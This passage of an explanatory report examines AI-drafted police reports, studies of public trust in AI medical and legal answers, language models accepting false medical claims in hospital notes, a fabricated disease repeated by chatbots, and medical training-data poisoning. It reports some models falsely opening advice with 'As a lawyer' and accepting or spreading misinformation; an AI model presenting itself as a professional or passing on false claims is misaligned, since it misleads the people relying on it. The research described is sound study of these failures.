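A signature makes a particular person answerable, and an officer who signs a report they know to be false risks their career. The officer was also at the scene and can compare the draft with what they remember. The Victorian team manager who signed off the report about the doll may have known the family only from the file, but could have caught the error without knowing them, because the two passages about the doll contradicted each other. If a reviewer can miss that contradiction, an extra signature from a supervisor is weak protection against subtler mistakes.

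An officer who signs an AI draft is mainly stating that they noticed nothing wrong with it, while an officer who writes the report has to make more decisions. Axon's sample draft contains the sentence "The driver acknowledged the infraction". Suppose the driver had only said "yeah" a few times while the officer was talking, which EFF points out people often do to show they are listening. An officer writing from scratch would have to decide whether that amounted to an admission, but one reading a draft might let the sentence pass because it isn't obviously false. The prosecutor would then have a confession to speeding that nobody had consciously decided to record.

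Writing also helps officers remember. Adams says that a sergeant would recall a report they wrote a year ago better than one they only read, and he expects officers to remember less as they move from writing reports to reviewing them. Trials often take place long after the event. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief in Fairfax County, Virginia, told the same podcast that one of the worst outcomes would be an officer testifying, "I don't know, the AI wrote that, I signed it".

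The signature would mean more if there were evidence of what the officer did before signing, such as retained drafts. If an officer corrected three sentences and added what the suspect was doing with his hands, they clearly read the draft. An unchanged draft is harder to interpret, because the officer may have checked every line and found it correct, or may not have read it. A label saying that AI helped to write the report doesn't show whether the officer checked it either.

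### Should police use these tools at all?

The case for AI-drafted police reports starts from how bad ordinary ones can be. Officers write them at the end of long shifts and forget details such as a witness's phone number. A recording preserves what people said more reliably than memory does. Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025) mostly warns about the risks, but it acknowledges that AI could in theory reduce accidental omissions and inconsistencies.

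Software can also remind officers what to ask. Quinn once wrote a list of questions for colleagues who took stolen-car reports, because he estimated that at least one in ten of those reports was false. Some newer products show officers similar questions, though Adams knows of no study that has tested them. Axon's study also found that Draft One used fewer vigorous action words, such as "run", about suspects. The company thinks this may help protect the presumption of innocence, but a report should still say that a suspect ran if that is what happened.

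But a report based on audio leaves out whatever nobody said aloud. Unless the officer adds it, the report won't include that a man was sweating or kept glancing at a closed door, details Quinn considers essential when someone may be lying. In Manchester, Adams and colleagues had officers trained to describe what they saw and did while the camera was running. That fills some gaps, but it also puts the officer's interpretation into the transcript. If an officer calls out that a suspect is resisting, the model may write that he resisted.

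The audio can also cause errors. An ACLU white paper (2024) cites customers who found that Draft One did worse with long interviews, car chases, loud places and background radio chatter. Techdirt recounts that in Heber City, Utah, AI report-writing software picked up the film *The Princess and the Frog* from a nearby television and produced a report in which an officer turned into a frog. Any reviewer will catch that error, but one like the case of the man who said "yeah" is much easier to miss. A Heber City sergeant says the technology still saves him six to eight hours a week.

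Human review is the usual answer to all these problems, but it is the part of the case with the least evidence. The experienced supervisors in the 2026 study doubted the accuracy of AI-assisted reports but approved them as often as the others. The defendant may not get a second chance to challenge the text. *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (Ferguson, 2025) points out that minor cases involve little further investigation, so the officer's account directly affects charges, pretrial detention and plea bargains. Insurers and investigators of police misconduct also rely on these reports, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*.

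Adams thinks it is unrealistic to tell police to avoid AI. He proposes that officers start with their own notes or dictation, use the model to turn these into prose, and then edit every sentence. This is better than starting from a transcript, because the officer decides which facts matter. But the Victorian worker described doing much the same, using AI to turn dot points into paragraphs and then checking them. The method depends on the final edit, the step a tired person is most likely to skip.

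Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refuse to accept any police narrative written with AI. A department that wants to keep the software could have officers record a brief account of what they saw before they open the draft. This would take a few minutes, reducing the time savings that are the product's selling point. But if the officer says that the driver "just kept saying yeah" and then signs a report in which the driver acknowledged the infraction, the driver's lawyer could question the officer about the discrepancy.

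## Experiments on whether people trust form over content

The senior officers who could not pick out the AI-assisted police reports were reading whole documents that differed in wording, layout and facts, so their judgments can't separate the effect of form from that of content. The lawsuits have the same limitation. Soelberg's profile had clinical headings, but its content was also what he wanted to hear, and we can't know how he would have responded to the same content without the headings.

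An experiment on borrowed authority needs to isolate the effect of form, meaning a text's genre and register. But AI text can also differ from a professional's in length, fluency, accuracy and the name attached to it, and any of these could explain why readers prefer it. Most experiments so far changed several of these factors together.

### Medical answers from GPT-3

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 patient questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors reply, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians put 56% of the AI answers in a high-accuracy group and 44% in a low-accuracy group. In the main experiment, 96 members of the public each read ten questions with one answer apiece, without knowing who had written it.

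| Average rating by the public | Doctors | GPT-3, low accuracy | GPT-3, high accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid (share answering yes) | 81% | 87% | 95% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.06 | 4.26 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.77 | 4.03 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 3.85 | 4.00 |

The low-accuracy answers scored slightly above the doctors' on every measure, but none of those gaps was statistically significant. The gap on trustworthiness was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. A separate group of 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, roughly what chance would produce, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

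An answer was labelled "low accuracy" even if three physicians thought it might be accurate and the fourth was sure it was. These physicians also knew they were rating an AI. Six other physicians later rated the AI's and the doctors' answers to all 150 questions without knowing the source and found no significant difference in accuracy. So the public may have been less gullible than the paper's title suggests.

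The doctors' answers were also hasty. One, about taping fingers for American football, contained the typos "iif" and "circulaiton". The doctors' and the AI's answers were similar in length (40 to 47 words on average), so length probably doesn't explain the ratings. Readers found the AI's answers easier to understand, so fluency is a more likely explanation. Genre doesn't explain them, because nobody in the experiment read anything that looked like a clinical document.

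GPT-3 dates from 2020, and a current chatbot would give far fewer bad answers. However, a small test in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) suggests that laypeople still struggle to tell better answers from worse ones. Five physicians saw clear differences between several chatbots' medical answers, while ten laypeople rated all the chatbots favourably.

### Legal advice that was shorter and harder to read

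Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues (2025), in *Objection Overruled!*, ran a similar comparison with 18 problems in British traffic, planning and property law. GPT-4o and three lawyers each wrote a paragraph of advice, and members of the public rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on it.

Fifty people who did not know the source rated the AI's advice 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. With 78 new participants, the ratings were 7.08 and 6.82. The standardised effect sizes were 0.55 and 0.37; researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Another 50 people, who saw a line naming the source, rated the two about equally (7.42 and 7.30). Most of the change was in trust in the lawyers' advice, which was higher when people knew a lawyer had written it. Knowing that an AI had written the other advice did not reduce their trust in it.

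The AI's advice averaged 124 words and the lawyers' 170. The AI's advice was harder to read, scoring 72 to the lawyers' 57 on Lix, a formula based on long words and long sentences. Scores above 60 indicate very difficult text. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that readers may have mistaken complexity for quality. That would be borrowed authority through register, but they didn't test it, and readers might have preferred the AI's advice anyway because it was shorter or more decisive.

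Another possible reason, which gets less attention, is that three of the AI's 18 answers opened with words such as "As a lawyer" or "As your legal advisor". Readers in the first two experiments saw these phrases, but the researchers removed them for the third, in which participants guessed the source of each answer. Each reader in the first two experiments saw nine AI answers, so a typical reader would have seen one or two false claims to be a lawyer.

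In that third experiment, 110 people distinguished the AI's advice from the lawyer's slightly better than chance. Given one text from each, they would have rated the lawyer's as more likely to come from a lawyer 59% of the time. Oddly, people could partly recognise the AI's advice and still preferred it, though different people took part in each experiment.

Nobody checked whether the advice was right. In one case a council had refused permission for a coloured metal fence. The AI cited two Acts of Parliament and advised the owner to comply. The lawyer explained that a fence within certain height limits normally needs no permission, and that the rules restrict its colour only in special places such as conservation areas. A layperson comparing the two paragraphs would struggle to tell that the AI had overlooked whether the fence needed permission at all.

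No one appears to have repeated either this experiment or the medical one with current models. The closest legal follow-up is *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), an analysis of posts by Reddit users who had taken legal advice from AI. Most didn't mention checking the advice before acting on it, and the analysis concludes that they relied on it because it read like a lawyer's and sounded reassuring. However, people may check things without mentioning it on Reddit, and they don't always know why they believed something. Respondents in *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) said that an objective tone raised their trust in AI health information, but they too may not know why they trusted it.

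### Citations, including random ones

Citations are part of a document's form, and researchers can add or remove them without changing anything else. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, some one, and some five. For part of the group, the links came at random from other participants' questions.

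Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so a single citation accounted for nearly all of the increase. Ding and colleagues report that trust rose even when the citations were random, but their data support this only weakly. In their statistical model, a citation raised trust by 0.39 points and being random lowered it by 0.27, which leaves random citations about 0.13 points ahead of none. They compared random citations with none directly only for answers whose citations the reader had checked, and for those answers trust was no higher with random citations. They also treated some 3,000 ratings as independent although each person gave about ten, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

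Participants counted as checking a citation if they moved the mouse over it to see its web address. They did this for fewer than one in ten of the answers that had citations. Those who checked trusted the answers less, but this doesn't show that checking lowered their trust, since people who already doubt an answer have more reason to check it. Participants who uncovered a random citation did not trust the chatbot's later answers any less.

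Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, provide better evidence that unsupported citations raise trust. They showed 4,927 American adults text from Google's AI-written search summaries, with or without references. Valid references and broken or invented ones raised trust equally. But the effect varied a lot by topic. It was significant for three of the nine questions, on jobs, police oversight and inflation, but not for those on vaccines and healthcare.

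Doctors may be open to the same influence. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical cases alone and with an AI's advice. The advice raised their accuracy from 71% to 83%. When the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, physicians kept their own answer 92% of the time if the advice had no citation, but only 35% of the time if it had one. Citations also raised their acceptance of correct advice from 34% to 77%.

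The drop from 92% to 35% is the most worrying result in this literature, but the study did not assign citations at random, so the citations may not explain all of it. The physicians themselves judged whether a citation supported the advice, and those already persuaded by the advice may have been more likely to say it did. Wrong answers with a plausible source may also have come from harder cases.

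These findings help explain how a citation like Dela Torre's *Carr v. Gateway* can get past a reader, since most readers don't look it up.

### A hedged text after a hundred rewrites

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, studied how a text changes as AI systems pass it on. In each of 100 rounds, a model received a text and an instruction to share the important parts with the next model. A final rewrite addressed a human reader. They began with ten versions of a paragraph about artificial sweeteners, ranging from extremely tentative to absurdly certain. All ten drifted towards the same moderately confident tone.

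About 200 people then read either the originals or the final rewrites and rated them on seven-point scales. Readers found the rewrite of the tentative text more credible (4.42 versus 3.78 for the original) and more convincing (4.32 versus 3.28), although the evidence behind it was no better. Their intention to use sweeteners was no higher, and if anything slightly lower, but they were more willing to share the text (4.20 versus 3.19). Sharing may be the behaviour that matters for documents such as the hypothetical custody assessment, since the harm occurs when somebody forwards them.

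The overconfident text gained just as much credibility from rewriting as the tentative one, so removing doubt can't be the whole explanation. Readers seem to have preferred an even, moderately confident tone, close to that of a clinical report, over either extreme. The originals were also strange to read (one called its claims a "mathematical fact"), so almost any editing might have improved them.

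In a related test, 100 rewrites cut a news article from 195 words to about 50, and hedges and quotations were among the first things lost. Readers of the final version answered 42% of factual questions correctly, against 81% for readers of the original. They noticed that something was missing and rated the short version as less informative. Few real documents go through 100 rewrites, but most of this loss happened in the first 20, and half the hedged statements were gone after about one rewrite.

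### Clinicians and patients who never existed

So far the readers have mostly been laypeople. Oren, Hertz-Palmor and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations*, asked 100 licensed clinicians to read short case descriptions of people with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and say whether an AI had written them. Eleven models wrote the cases from three kinds of instruction:

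- **Basic details only:** the model received facts such as the patient's age, occupation and type of trauma. Clinicians attributed 78% of these cases to AI.
- **Details and symptoms:** the model also received statements of the kind patients make about themselves. Clinicians attributed 51% to AI.
- **Full clinical formulation:** the model also received a map of how this patient's memories, beliefs and habits keep the disorder going, and had to revise the text until it reflected the map. Clinicians attributed 15% to AI.

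With the full formulation, no clinician attributed a case by GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro to AI. Each model's cases received only about 50 ratings, so the true rate for either could be as high as 7%. The clinicians also had no human-written cases for comparison, so there is no way to know how often they would have attributed a colleague's work to AI.

The clinicians judged authorship and quality but were not asked whether they would act on what they read. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that form alone persuades. The cases written from basic details had the right genre and met nearly all the diagnostic criteria for PTSD, yet clinicians usually recognised them as AI-written. The others were convincing because they gave specific detail about how one thing led to another in the patient's life. In one case, a woman who felt flawed for reacting so strongly avoided anything stressful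 and noted the exits in every room.

A user who asks a chatbot to assess a real person may supply that kind of detail. The mother in the custody example could describe four cancelled visits, a quarrel and a week of silence. Her details would make the assessment more convincing, even to a clinician, although they all come from one side of the dispute.

### Brain scans and legalese

Well before chatbots, psychologists were studying whether borrowing technical form makes an explanation more convincing. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg, Keil and colleagues gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, some with irrelevant information about the brain. Laypeople and students on a neuroscience course found the bad explanations more satisfying with the brain information than without it, but experts did not.

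The finding that neuroscience makes explanations more satisfying has held up, but technical language may not be the cause. In *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) found that length and neuroscience each independently made an explanation more satisfying. Neuroscience jargon had no more effect than a plain mention of the brain, so readers seem to have responded more to the subject than to the technical wording.

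The evidence that brain images persuade people is weaker. McCabe and Castel (2008), in *Seeing Is Believing*, reported that people rated the reasoning in a science article more highly when a brain scan accompanied it. Michael, Newman and colleagues tried to build on that result but could not reproduce it. *On the (Non)Persuasive Power of a Brain Image* (2013) describes the ten replications they then ran with nearly 2,000 people. When they pooled their data with the original study's, the image had little or no effect.

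*Neuroimages as Evidence in a Mens Rea Defense* by Schweitzer, Saks and colleagues (2011) is the closest of these older studies to a courtroom. They gave 1,476 people eligible for jury service written summaries of criminal cases in which an expert testified about the defendant's mental disorder. Adding brain images to the expert's testimony did not change the verdicts. Neuroscience testimony did more than clinical psychology testimony to persuade people that the defendant had less control over his actions, but the verdicts stayed the same, so changing what people think of a document does not always change what they decide.

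Legalese, the dense style of contracts and statutes, seems to impress lawyers less than one might expect. In *Even Lawyers Do Not Like Legalese* (2023), the cognitive scientists Eric Martínez, Francis Mollica and Edward Gibson gave American lawyers contract passages with the same meaning in legalese and in plain English. The lawyers understood and remembered the plain versions better, preferred them, and thought them just as enforceable. *Even Laypeople Use Legalese* (2024), a later study by the same group, found that people without legal training also wrote in a convoluted style when drafting a law. They may have felt that a law needs to sound like one.

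### The same text in a different layout

A few experiments come close to changing only the form. *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023) showed about 600 people the same texts as a ChatGPT reply, a Wikipedia page or raw text. The layout made no clear difference to how credible people found them. This is evidence against the simple theory that people trust any official-looking page. But it may not apply to clinical and legal documents, which, unlike an encyclopaedia entry, can imply that someone has examined a patient or sworn an oath.

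Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, showed 405 people in Poland two true and two false health claims as an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. The true claims scored equally well in all three formats. On a five-point scale, the false ones scored 2.17 as an article, 2.56 as a conversation and 2.83 as a forum post, so the most formal layout made people more sceptical of false claims. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* also reports that conversation makes information more credible, although its participants only watched or listened to somebody else's search.

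This is only weak evidence against the idea of borrowed authority, because an online article is a poor stand-in for a psychologist's report. Readers know that anyone can publish an article. The forum posts also came from a username that suggested health expertise, which may have given them some authority. There were only two false claims, one of them in favour of drinking urine, so the pattern could easily change with other material.

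The table sorts the main experiments by what they varied.

| Study | What differed between versions | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Aral | Source label alone | Trust fell slightly when the label said AI, though this did not survive one of their checks |
| Li and Aral | References alone | Trust rose, even with invalid references |
| *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* | Layout alone | No clear difference |
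| Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero | Layout and apparent source | False claims were least credible as an article |
| Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2023) | Register, with the meaning fixed | Lawyers preferred plain English |
| Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins | Length and neuroscience, separately | Each made explanations more satisfying |
| Shekar and colleagues | Author, accuracy and fluency, at similar length | The public rated AI answers as highly as doctors', or higher |
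| Schneiders and colleagues | Author, length, register and content | The public preferred the AI's advice if they didn't know the source |

None of them changed fluency alone. That is a serious gap, because fluency is what chatbots add most reliably.

### An experiment that would isolate the genre

No one appears to have published an experiment comparing the decisions readers make when the same claim is presented as a clinical, legal or forensic document and when it is presented as ordinary prose. The custody dispute could be adapted into one.

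The participants could be school staff. They read that a girl's father has come to collect her, and that her mother has sent the school a document about him. The document contains the mother's complaints about him, followed by the claim that they are consistent with narcissistic traits. Half the participants get it as a letter, and the other half get the same statements in the same order under the headings "Background", "Presentation" and "Conclusion".

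Within each half, some participants are told that a chatbot wrote the text from the mother's account, and others that a psychologist wrote it from the same account. The evidence is then equally one-sided under both labels. A group told nothing about the source would also be useful, because people usually receive such documents without that information.

Participants then choose to let the girl go with her father, refuse, or phone someone first. Afterwards they say whether they think the writer ever met the father. That question tests borrowed authority directly, because nothing in the text states that the two met and only the form could suggest it.

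This design can't change the genre without also changing the content slightly, because a heading such as "Presentation" tells readers that what follows is what a clinician observed. Researchers could add a version with neutral headings such as "Part 1" and "Part 2". If readers trusted that version as much as the clinical one, the cause would be tidiness rather than genre.

The experiment would need to be large. Suppose 30% of staff would refuse after reading the letter and 40% after reading the assessment. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, researchers would need about 350 people for each format, or 700 in all. Testing whether the chatbot label removes the effect would take more people, because it means comparing two gaps. If the label removed the effect completely, detecting this would take nearly 700 people for each of the four combinations of format and label, or about 2,700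 in total. Researchers should also use a dozen or more disputes, so that the result doesn't depend on the details of one case.

Telling readers that a chatbot wrote the text would offer little protection if the headings led more staff to refuse even when they knew this. But if the headings had that effect only when the source was missing, a notice that stayed with the document would help a great deal.

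## When the reader is another AI: false advice in hospital notes

A language model may now read a document before any person does. Hospitals use models to summarise patients' records, and an insurer or a court could use one to sort claims or filings. These models were trained on text in which clinical language mostly came from clinicians, so they may be more likely to accept a false statement if it looks like part of a medical record.

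Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai and elsewhere tested this in a study published in The Lancet Digital Health in February 2026. They gave 20 models 3.4 million prompts containing false medical claims, according to The Lancet's *Large language models and misinformation*. Mount Sinai's press release, *Can Medical AI Lie?*, gives lower figures of nine models and more than a million prompts.

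### Cold milk for internal bleeding

*Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* describes the three sets of texts that the false claims came from. For the first, two doctors took real discharge notes, which hospitals write when a patient leaves, and added one false recommendation to each. For the second, doctors chose 140 examples of health misinformation from more than 760 posts on Reddit. For the third, doctors made up and checked 300 short clinical cases.

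One altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to "drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms". Several models accepted this as ordinary medical guidance. Such bleeding can need urgent treatment, which a patient who relied on milk could delay getting.

With neutral prompts, the models accepted about 32% of the false claims overall. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* gives 46.1% for the hospital notes and 8.9% for the Reddit posts. In Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026), one of the study's senior researchers put the figure for notes at almost 47%. The models rarely accepted the false claims in the made-up cases, so the overall figure probably reached 32% because most of the prompts used hospital notes.

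The neutral prompts asked the model to look for incorrect medical information. A hospital that asks a model only to summarise a note gives it no such instruction, so the model might pass on more errors.

The results varied widely between models:

| Model or group | False claims accepted |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.6% |
| Models with more than 30 billion parameters | Usually under 25% |
| Models specialised for medicine | 30% to 55% |
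| Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters | Over 45% on average |
| Gemma-3-4B-it, a small Google model | Up to 64% |

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and models with more of them are usually more capable. One medical model, MediPhi, scored 0%, but only because it refused to answer almost everything. The range for medical models comes from DHInsights' *AI is susceptible to authoritative-sounding false health claims, just like humans* (2026).

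Medical training did not help, and *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Breazeal, 2025) reports a similar pattern. A typical general-purpose model gave hallucination-free answers 77% of the time, against 51% for a typical medical model. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models have replaced most of the others in the Omar study, so the study's percentages are a poor guide to how the best models of late 2026 would perform in hospitals.

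### The same claim with a senior doctor's endorsement

The researchers also presented each claim in ten other ways, each based on a well-known logical fallacy. One version added that many people supported the claim, and another added that ignoring it could have serious medical consequences. Science-Based Medicine quotes the appeal to authority, in which "a senior clinician with over 20 years of experience" endorsed the recommendation.

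Most of these additions made the models less likely to accept the claim. The appeal to popularity cut acceptance from 32% to about 12%. Only the appeal to authority and the warning about consequences raised it, to 35% and 34%. Neither changed acceptance much for the Reddit posts.

Models may have learned in training to associate phrases such as "everyone knows" with bad arguments. When researchers asked whether a neutral prompt contained a fallacy, some models wrongly answered yes up to 62% of the time.

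### Was it the wording or the claim?

Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concluded that a claim's wording affects these models more than its truth does. The gap between 46% and 9% seems to support this, but the notes and the Reddit posts contained different claims. Science-Based Medicine describes the two sets as the same claims in different styles, which does not match Mount Sinai's account of how the researchers built them.

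The difference in content between the Reddit posts and the notes could matter a great deal. The Reddit posts included the claim that taking Tylenol during pregnancy causes autism, and others about rectal garlic and mammograms. A model's training data probably includes many rebuttals of the more famous myths. The doctors' additions to the notes were milder and mostly new, such as advice to avoid citrus fruit before laboratory tests or to dissolve a laxative in hot water to activate it. Patients do have to avoid certain foods before some tests, so a busy nurse might not question the citrus advice either.

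The made-up cases are further evidence that form alone doesn't determine whether a model accepts a false claim. They were clinical texts too, yet the models seldom accepted the false claims in them. Those claims may have been easier to spot, in which case content explains at least part of the difference.

The fallacy prompts are a better control because they keep the claim the same. Presentation can matter a lot, since an appeal to popularity lowered acceptance by 20 percentage points. But the senior doctor's endorsement raised it by only three, far less than the 37-point gap between the notes and the posts. Even those three points may not all be due to authority. In the examples that Science-Based Medicine quotes, the question in the neutral prompt is whether the recommendation contains anything incorrect, while the question in the authority prompt is whether it is correct. A model that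 tends to answer yes would reject the claim in the first case and accept it in the second.

So the study gives good evidence that these models missed many false recommendations in hospital notes, but it doesn't show how much of the problem came from the notes' form. Researchers could test this by swapping the claims, putting the cold milk claim in a Reddit post and the garlic claim in a discharge note.

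They would also need to include true claims. The study measured how often models accepted false ones, so a model that rejected everything on Reddit would have scored perfectly even though it also rejected a lot of sound advice.

### True claims with invented citations

Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, tested true claims as well as false ones. Their benchmark, AuthorityBench, contains about 110,000 claims from law, medicine, science and general knowledge. They paired true and false claims with real and invented citations, in all four combinations, and also showed each claim without a citation. They counted an answer as an error if the model accepted a false claim or denied a true one. Another model graded the answers, and its verdicts mostly matched those of human annotators on a sample of 1,500.

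Across all seven models tested, adding a citation of either kind increased the average error rate. The worst combination in every model was a true claim with an invented citation, which raised errors by 3 to 22 percentage points. The table shows how often four of the models got true claims wrong.

| Model | No citation | Invented citation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 mini | 18% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32% | 47% |
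| Gemma 4 31B | 13% | 23% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% | 16% |

Khurana and colleagues call this a failure of reasoning "under authority pressure", which is a strange description because the citation was attached to support a true claim. Deferring to the citation would have led the models to accept the claim more often, but they rejected it more often, as though the citation had made it less credible.

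When the claims were false, invented citations made Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT 5.4 mini and Llama 3.1 8B more accurate, by about 14 points in Llama's case. They made the two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini slightly less accurate, and had no clear effect on DeepSeek. So a citation seems to make some models doubt a claim whether it is true or false, but in the experiments on people, citations mostly raised trust.

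Some of that doubt may have been reasonable, because about half the citations came from a different field than the claim. A statement about a film could cite a medical journal. The effect was largest for general knowledge, where two models got more than three quarters of the true claims wrong when they came with an invented citation.

The prestige of the journal made no consistent difference. An invented article in an obscure journal had about as much effect as one in *Nature*. The position of the citation mattered more. Most models did worst when the prompt began with "According to" and the source, and nearly all did best when it gave only an author and year.

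Citations affected the models' error rates less on legal claims than on other claims, and often had no significant effect. DeepSeek made errors on 7% of legal claims with a legal citation and 36% with a citation from another field. Khurana and colleagues suggest that the distinctive style of case names and law-report abbreviations leads models to apply a stricter standard. The models also made few errors on legal claims to begin with, which left less room to see differences between them.

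The AuthorityBench results do not justify letting a model screen court papers unsupervised, because the benchmark tested whether models judged short legal claims correctly, not whether they noticed that a cited case did not exist. ChatGPT confirmed the false citation of *Carr v. Gateway*, and GPT-4o gave high marks to the AI-written Polish judgments that human examiners had failed.

### Bixonimania

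Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented a disease called bixonimania, which appeared in a blog post in March 2024. Too much blue light from screens supposedly caused sore eyes and discoloured eyelids. The team then posted two preprints, papers put online without peer review, on 26 April and 6 May.

The preprints looked like research papers, but their text showed they were a hoax. One included the sentence "This entire paper is made up" and described its 50 participants as invented. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and the authors thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, as Osmanovic Thunström explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*.

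That April, chatbots were already repeating the claims. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and that Google's Gemini blamed it on blue light. Companies usually take months to train and release a model, so these early answers probably came from live web searches. Chatbots were less likely to mention bixonimania to a user who only described symptoms. In Osmanovic Thunström's tests, the chatbot first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens.

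Then a paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal, cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes that this made chatbots treat the disease as more credible, although her experiment could not isolate the effect of one citation. The paper's authors may have found the preprint through an AI tool, but they can't have read it carefully. The journal retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, and *Nature* reported the hoax a week later.

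Several chatbots have since corrected their answers. This is weak evidence that they have become better at spotting fake diseases, because bixonimania now has a Wikipedia page that identifies it as invented. Published corrections don't always work. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false online claims both before and after it published articles about those claims.

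People with something to sell can exploit the same weakness. *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (Simon Fraser University, November 2026) reported that researchers had asked six chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy. Clinics market stem cell treatments for all three, and the chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from private providers.

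False documents can also enter a model's training data. According to NYU Langone, a study in *Nature Medicine* found that replacing as little as 0.001% of the data with medical misinformation significantly increased the risk of harmful answers.

### How one system's output becomes another's evidence

Hospital records can form a similar loop without a hoax, because AI systems now write some of the notes that other AI systems read. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025), GPT-4's hallucinations were most common in the section on the plan for the patient. The next reader is likely to act on that section, and it is close to where the doctors in the Omar study put their false recommendations. Most of GPT-4's errors were minor, with an average potential harm of 0.57 on a scale up to 7.

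The problem has persisted since GPT-4. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a more recent study of a tool built into a hospital's records system. The tool regularly invented clinical details and ignored most of the patient's records.

DHInsights gives an example of how such an error could start. A patient repeats a health myth, the doctor explains why it is wrong, and an AI scribe records the myth as the doctor's advice. If another model later writes the patient's discharge instructions from that note, its source is a real medical record that gives the myth as advice under the doctor's name.

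The same could happen to the custody assessment. Suppose the girl's school uses a model to summarise her file, and the summary includes "a previous psychological assessment found narcissistic traits in the father". The summary now states that an assessment took place, when the mother's document only looked like one because of its headings. Anyone reading the summary also can't see that the document was unsigned, or notice any odd phrasing that might have made them suspicious. If a social worker then quotes the school's summary, a third model reading both documents might count them as two independent sources.

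Repetition of this kind may make a model more likely to accept a claim. Khurana and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Schuster, Gautam and Markert, which found that models usually prefer information backed by institutions, but that repeating a claim from less credible sources can reverse this preference.

An insurer that screens claims with a model faces a similar risk. A claimant could attach a medical report written by a chatbot, and the model might list it as supporting evidence. Staff who read only the model's summary may not check the report itself. The risk is smaller if the system routinely sends the original report to a person before the insurer pays or refuses a claim.

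### Defences that researchers have tested

The simplest defence is a warning in the prompt. In a 2025 study, Omar and colleagues gave six models 300 medical cases containing made-up diseases, test results or symptoms. Without safeguards, the models repeated or elaborated on the false details in up to 83% of cases (Medical Economics, 2025). The researchers then added one sentence to the prompt warning that the information might be inaccurate (Becker's Hospital Review, *AI chatbots spread medical misinformation, Mount Sinai finds*). Klang told HIT Consultant (2025) that this cut the errors "nearly in half".

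That is a large improvement for one sentence, but about half the errors remain. A warning might also make a model doubt accurate entries. This risk is worth testing because the models in AuthorityBench often denied true claims.

Having the model reason step by step before it answers also helps. Breazeal reports that this significantly reduced medical hallucinations in 86% of comparisons and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 88% to over 97%. Many leading models now reason this way by default, so they may well do better than those in the Omar study. Using a larger model is less dependable. Larger models generally accepted fewer false claims in the Omar study, but size did not predict which models did better in AuthorityBench.

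In HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation*, Cambridge psychologists Sander van der Linden and Yara Kyrychenko propose training a model on false health claims while explicitly instructing it to produce misinformation. The model would then associate such claims with that instruction, and should be less likely to repeat them when asked to be helpful. They have not shown that this works for medical records.

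Mount Sinai's researchers also want systems to check medical claims against outside evidence before presenting them as fact. This could catch the false advice about cold milk, which a medical reference would contradict, but not "Mr D. displays grandiosity", because medical references contain no information about Mr D. For statements about a particular person, the system would have to track who made each one and whether they had examined that person. The school's summary could then read "an unsigned document supplied by the mother describes the father as narcissistic", and staff would know to ask her who wrote it.

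## Court rules on AI in affidavits and witness statements

A school has to work out for itself how to record who said what about Mr D, but courts have long had rules for this. A witness describes what she saw or heard, signs the account, and answers questions about it. Judges now have to decide how much of the account a chatbot may write. New South Wales bans the use of generative AI to write any of it. In England and Wales, the Civil Justice Council (CJC), which advises on the civil courts, wants witnesses to declare that AI did not affect the substance.

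### The ban in New South Wales

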